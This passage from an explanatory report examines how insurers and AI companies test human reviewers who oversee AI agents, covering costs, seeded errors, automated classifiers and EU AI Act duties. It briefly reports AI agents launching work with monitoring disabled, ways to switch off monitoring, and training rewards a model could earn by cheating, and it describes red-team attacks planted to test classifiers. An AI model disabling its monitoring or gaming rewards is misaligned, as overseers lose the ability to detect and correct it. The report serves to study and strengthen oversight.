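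The table doesn't include unaided practice. Having every reviewer assess claims without the agent for half a day a week would take about 3,000 hours a year and nearly double the total. Part of that time would also provide the second look at colleagues' approvals that the insurer needs anyway.

The programme costs £94,200, and the team checks 880,000 payments a year. If 2% of them are faulty, raising the hit rate by one percentage point stops 176 more bad payments, at £535 each. If only 0.2% are faulty, the same improvement costs £5,350 per payment stopped. Nobody has measured how much a programme like this raises the hit rate, so the insurer can't assume that better detection will cover the cost. The stronger reason to buy it is that the insurer spends about £880,000 a year on human review and, without tests, doesn't know how well that review works.

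### Fewer reviews behind an automated check

The insurer could instead let software examine every payment and send only the doubtful ones to people. Suppose the software clears 95% of the 4,000 daily payments and refers the other 200. If reviewers check those 200 and a random 1% of the cleared payments, at ten minutes per payment, the insurer needs six reviewers instead of 20.

Suppose also that 80 of the day's payments are faulty, the software refers 68 of them, and reviewers with ten minutes to spend reject 90% of those. The table compares this with a team that reviews every payment and catches 80% of the faulty ones.

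| | Review everything | Automated check, then people |
|---|---|---|
| Payments people review per day | 4,000 | 238 |
| Hours of review per year | 29,300 | 8,700 |
| Hours for testing the reviewers | 3,100 | 1,000 |
| Faulty payments stopped per day | 64 | 61 |

The smaller team saves about 22,700 hours a year and lets through about 600 more bad payments. For this kind of choice, Lijo proposes calculating the break-even defect cost, which is the time saved divided by the extra errors. Here it is 37 hours, or about £1,100. Reviewing everything is worth the money only if a typical bad payment costs the insurer more than that, before counting the cost of running the software.

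The result depends heavily on the large team's actual hit rate. If it were 70% instead of 80%, the large team would stop only 56 bad payments a day, and the smaller team would be both cheaper and safer. An insurer that has never tested its reviewers can't tell which case it is in.

### The case for the automated check

In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands and people blocked 14%. A company can also change software and test it again within days. Anthropic hired Apollo Research to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, strengthened the classifier against the attacks that succeeded, and had Apollo test it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had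 caught. No retraining course for human reviewers in the phishing or airport studies has produced a before-and-after result nearly as clear.

An automated check also makes faults more common among the payments people review. In the example above, 34% of the payments the software refers to reviewers are faulty, compared with 2% of all payments, so the prevalence effect should be much weaker. Reviewers also have five times as long for each payment.

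Ghanem argues that approving every action at high volume catches fewer errors than letting a machine act within strict limits and auditing a sample afterwards. That is plausible, but it rests on older research into complacency, not a direct comparison of the two arrangements. A sampled audit finds an error only after the action, so it suits payments the insurer can recover.

### The case for keeping people

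Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Claude Code also goes back to asking the user for approval if its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

An automated check can have the same blind spots as the agent, particularly if both run on related models. It can also stop working without anyone noticing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents launched work with monitoring disabled, and Anthropic's acknowledgement that there are simple ways to turn its monitoring off. People may notice evidence that no classifier receives, such as a customer complaint or an odd bank statement.

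But people moved behind an automated check can still misjudge its warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models learn, faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, and a person had to decide each case. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

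Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Its account shows that reviewers dismissed some correct flags, but not how many. An insurer with the smaller team should plant some errors that the software flags correctly but that look like false alarms, and count how many its reviewers dismiss.

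### When human approval is not worth maintaining

Ghanem judges each kind of action by five properties: how much harm a mistake would do, how easily someone can undo it, how urgent the decision is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an outsider could manipulate the information behind it. A machine can act alone if mistakes are minor and quick to undo, the independent check is good, and outsiders can't manipulate the information. If one of those conditions fails, it can still act within preset limits while a person audits a sample of its actions and can stop it. Severe or irreversible actions need a person's approval each time, provided there is time for a proper review.

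At the insurer, a small payment into an account the customer has used for years might meet the test for acting within limits. A payment to a new account does not, because a fraudster may have supplied the account number and the insurer may never get the money back. One agent can therefore need both arrangements.

Approving each item stops being worthwhile in several situations, most clearly when errors are so rare and minor that looking for them takes more time than missing them would waste. In the earlier example, where checking an item took half a minute and missing an error wasted an hour, this happened below an error rate of 0.83%.

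By Lijo's rule, the insurer would need about 360 audited payments in a row without an error to show that an agent's error rate is below such a threshold. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, comfortably below the threshold, would pass that test only about 16% of the time. To have an 80% chance of showing that such an agent is below the threshold, the insurer would have to audit about 4,000 payments and allow for a few errors among them. At two minutes each, that is 133 hours, or about a day's work for the team of 20. The audit is short compared with the 29,300 hours of yearly work that the decision covers, but the insurer must repeat it when the model behind the agent changes.

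Stopping too late is also safer than stopping too early. In Lijo's model, when errors are common, a worker who underestimates the error rate by a factor of ten loses nearly five times as much as one who overestimates it by the same factor.

Approval is also a waste of money if reviewers add almost nothing to an automated check, as happened in Anthropic's experiment. It is also wasteful if they have too little time to judge an item, or if they can't do the task without the agent and nobody plans to teach them. Ghanem writes that a reviewer without the necessary competence, information and time "is not oversight and should not be counted as such".

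Even then, people have to decide what the agent should do, answer for the results and be able to shut it down. They also have to notice when a rule is unfair to customers, because a classifier that checks payments against the company's rules can't detect that. They can do all this without approving payments one by one.

### What an assessor should ask for

An outside assessor, such as a regulator or a large customer, should ask for raw records and not only a summary. The most useful are:

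- the log of every decision for a month that the assessor chooses, with the times at which the reviewer opened and decided each item;
- every seeded failure in that period, including any that the company withdrew or excluded from the scores;
- the answer keys, with the dates on which each entered and left the library;
- the seeding rate, the number of tests and the false alarm rate behind every reported hit rate;
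- the rota that people actually worked, not only the planned one;
- what the company did after each missed test that met its own trigger for action;
- the automated flags that reviewers dismissed, with their reasons.

If these records are missing tests from the worst weeks, the average will look too good. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to make sure its data from testing airport screeners were complete and to use them fully.

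Simple arithmetic can show that a claim is impossible. Suppose a company says that ten people review 5,000 payments a day and typically spend two minutes on each. Each person would have to read for 16 hours and 40 minutes a day. Either they don't review every payment, or most of the two minutes is waiting time.

The assessor should also bring new planted errors. Giving each of 20 reviewers five of these over a week would produce 100 results, enough to measure the team's hit rate to within about eight percentage points. If the company reports a 95% hit rate on its own tests and the team catches only 70% of the assessor's errors, the company's planted errors are probably too easy or too familiar. The gap may also arise because the assessor's errors are unusually hard, so people who do the same work elsewhere should try them first.

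### Which indicators count

Ghanem lists seven conditions for effective human review, with an indicator for each. The last column of this table adds a sign that each condition may be documented but not met in practice.

| Condition | Ghanem's indicator | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Regular tests with planted errors and no AI help | The only evidence is training certificates |
| Time | Typical review time against the time available; length of the queue | The claimed reviews would take more hours than staff work |
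| Information | An audit of decision records for missing fields | Reviewers see the agent's summary but can't open the source documents |
| Judgement before seeing the AI's | Share of decisions with an earlier judgement on record; rate of disagreement | The recorded judgements almost always match the AI's |
| Vigilance | Hit rate on planted errors over time; override rate against the AI's measured error rate | Scores stay near 100% and nobody has changed the library |
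| Independence | Reporting lines; a register of conflicts of interest | The reviewers' manager has a target for fast approvals |
| Power to stop the AI | Time taken to stop it in drills | Nobody has ever held a drill |

Some of these indicators deserve more weight than others. An organisation chart can show that reviewers report to a separate department even if they approve everything. Hit rates on planted errors and the time taken to stop the agent are harder to fake, because staff have to demonstrate the skill being measured. An assessor with only a day should concentrate on those two measures.

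Comparing the override rate with the error rate works best for detecting reviewers who aren't checking. If 20 of 1,000 payments are faulty, a reviewer who catches just one in five faulty payments has a 99% chance of rejecting at least one of them, so someone who rejects nothing is almost certainly not reviewing. But a reviewer who rejects 20 payments may have picked the wrong 20, so a plausible override rate is only weak evidence that the reviewer is catching errors.

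An assessor can also learn from asking reviewers when they last missed a test, what happened next and how they can tell a test from a real payment. If nobody remembers missing one, or everybody knows that tests arrive on Monday mornings, the reported scores mean little.

### Two fields where the law requires tests

The law already requires some other fields to test people on cases with known answers. In the US, airport screeners must undergo operational tests as well as a yearly proficiency review. The TSA and European airports also use threat image projection.

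Federal regulations require most American clinical laboratories that perform moderately or highly complex tests on patients' samples to also analyse samples from an approved outside programme, typically five samples three times a year for each type of measurement. A laboratory normally needs to get 80% correct. Repeated failure can lead to sanctions, including an order to stop offering that test. Staff must handle the samples as they would patients' samples, and must not send them to another laboratory or compare answers.

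These rules are a useful model for AI review because an outside body chooses the samples and holds the answers. But staff normally know which samples are tests, which gives them a reason to take more care with those samples and makes a rule against special treatment hard to enforce.

### Blind and announced tests

*Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985) reported a blind test of 13 laboratories. The US Centers for Disease Control sent them prepared urine samples through the methadone clinics they served, so that the samples appeared to come from patients. The share of samples that laboratories missed ranged from 0% to 100% for cocaine and from 5% to 100% for morphine. The researchers concluded that laboratories took greater care over samples they knew to be tests than over routine ones.

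The technology is 40 years old, so the error rates are weak evidence about laboratories today, but the difference in care probably carries over. Evans and colleagues' radiologists also did worse in routine work than in a test session, though cancers are rarer in routine work, which probably explains part of that gap.

Blind tests are harder to run, but a forensic laboratory in Houston has run them. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2020) reports that between 2015 and 2018, the laboratory's quality staff added 973 invented samples to ordinary casework, in areas such as toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. Because the invented cases went through the normal submission process, they also tested how the laboratory received and handled evidence, which a sample marked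 as a test would not.

An assessor should therefore give more weight to errors planted in the live queue than to an announced exam. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cautions that even seeded tests plausibly overstate how well reviewers detect real errors, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. An assessor can roughly gauge this effect by asking reviewers afterwards which items they thought were tests, as someone apparently did for the Houston figures.

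### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act puts duties on both the company that develops a high-risk AI system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

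Article 26 requires the user organisation to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor how the system works and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must suspend use and report the risk.

Neither article sets a minimum hit rate or requires seeded tests. An organisation could try to show compliance with job descriptions and training records alone. Test results would be much better evidence that the people overseeing the AI have the competence the Act requires.

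Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that pays small property claims is probably not on the list. An insurer that also uses AI to price health insurance has until December 2027 to prepare, enough time to collect a year of test results.

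### What AI companies disclose

AI companies use thousands of agents in their own research, and most of the oversight is automatic. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports, from Anthropic's disclosures, that the company's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week and that people review about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. Since the monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, people review at most about one record in a million. OpenAI's figures imply that people review between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding agents' runs.

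A low share isn't necessarily a failure, because 50 careful reviews of the right cases could be more useful than a million hasty ones. But the value of those reviews then depends almost entirely on how the software chooses the 50 cases.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document that Anthropic published in August 2026, describes that choice. After the monitors flag a record, further software removes common false alarms and summarises the rest, so that researchers see only the most worrying actions. This cut false alarms by a factor of about 185. In two cases, it also discarded most of the harmful records that the monitors had correctly flagged.

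Neither company has published a seeded test of the human reviewers at the end of this process. Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate the summaries or the human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Apollo Research has, however, tested automated monitors at both companies with planted failures. Anthropic has also acknowledged that reviewers dismissed correct flags when vetting training environments. That is a different process, but it is a good reason to want similar test results for human reviewers.

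Apollo Research proposes that companies report the share of seeded flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, that both monitors and human reviewers miss. It wants a US government centre for AI standards to develop the measure and outside assessors to check the companies' reports.

Suppose monitors flag 90% of planted flaws, later software passes half of those to reviewers, and reviewers recognise 80% of what reaches them. The company could truthfully report a 90% detection rate for its monitors, but the whole process would catch only 36% of the flaws. Companies should report both the combined figure and the result for each stage, because the combined figure doesn't show which stage failed. In this example, only 45% of planted flaws reach reviewers, so the company would have to plant about 220 to get 100 results for the human stage.

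Apollo Research would apply a similar test to major decisions that companies say they reserve for people, such as whether to deploy a new model. Each company would give the responsible managers deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents and report how many they reject. This would be much harder to run than a test of payment reviewers. A company makes few such decisions a year, senior managers would probably discuss a strange proposal with each other, and a planted one would need very reliable safeguards against anyone acting on it. Practice sessions with past decisions may be the only realistic version of the test.

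Who controls the test matters as much as its design. Apollo Research calls one assessment of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research the most extensive independent assessment so far. Yet the published version left out most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on the computing power devoted to safety was dropped midway. A company that can choose the planted flaws, exclude awkward results and decide what to publish could report a low miss rate without having capable reviewers.
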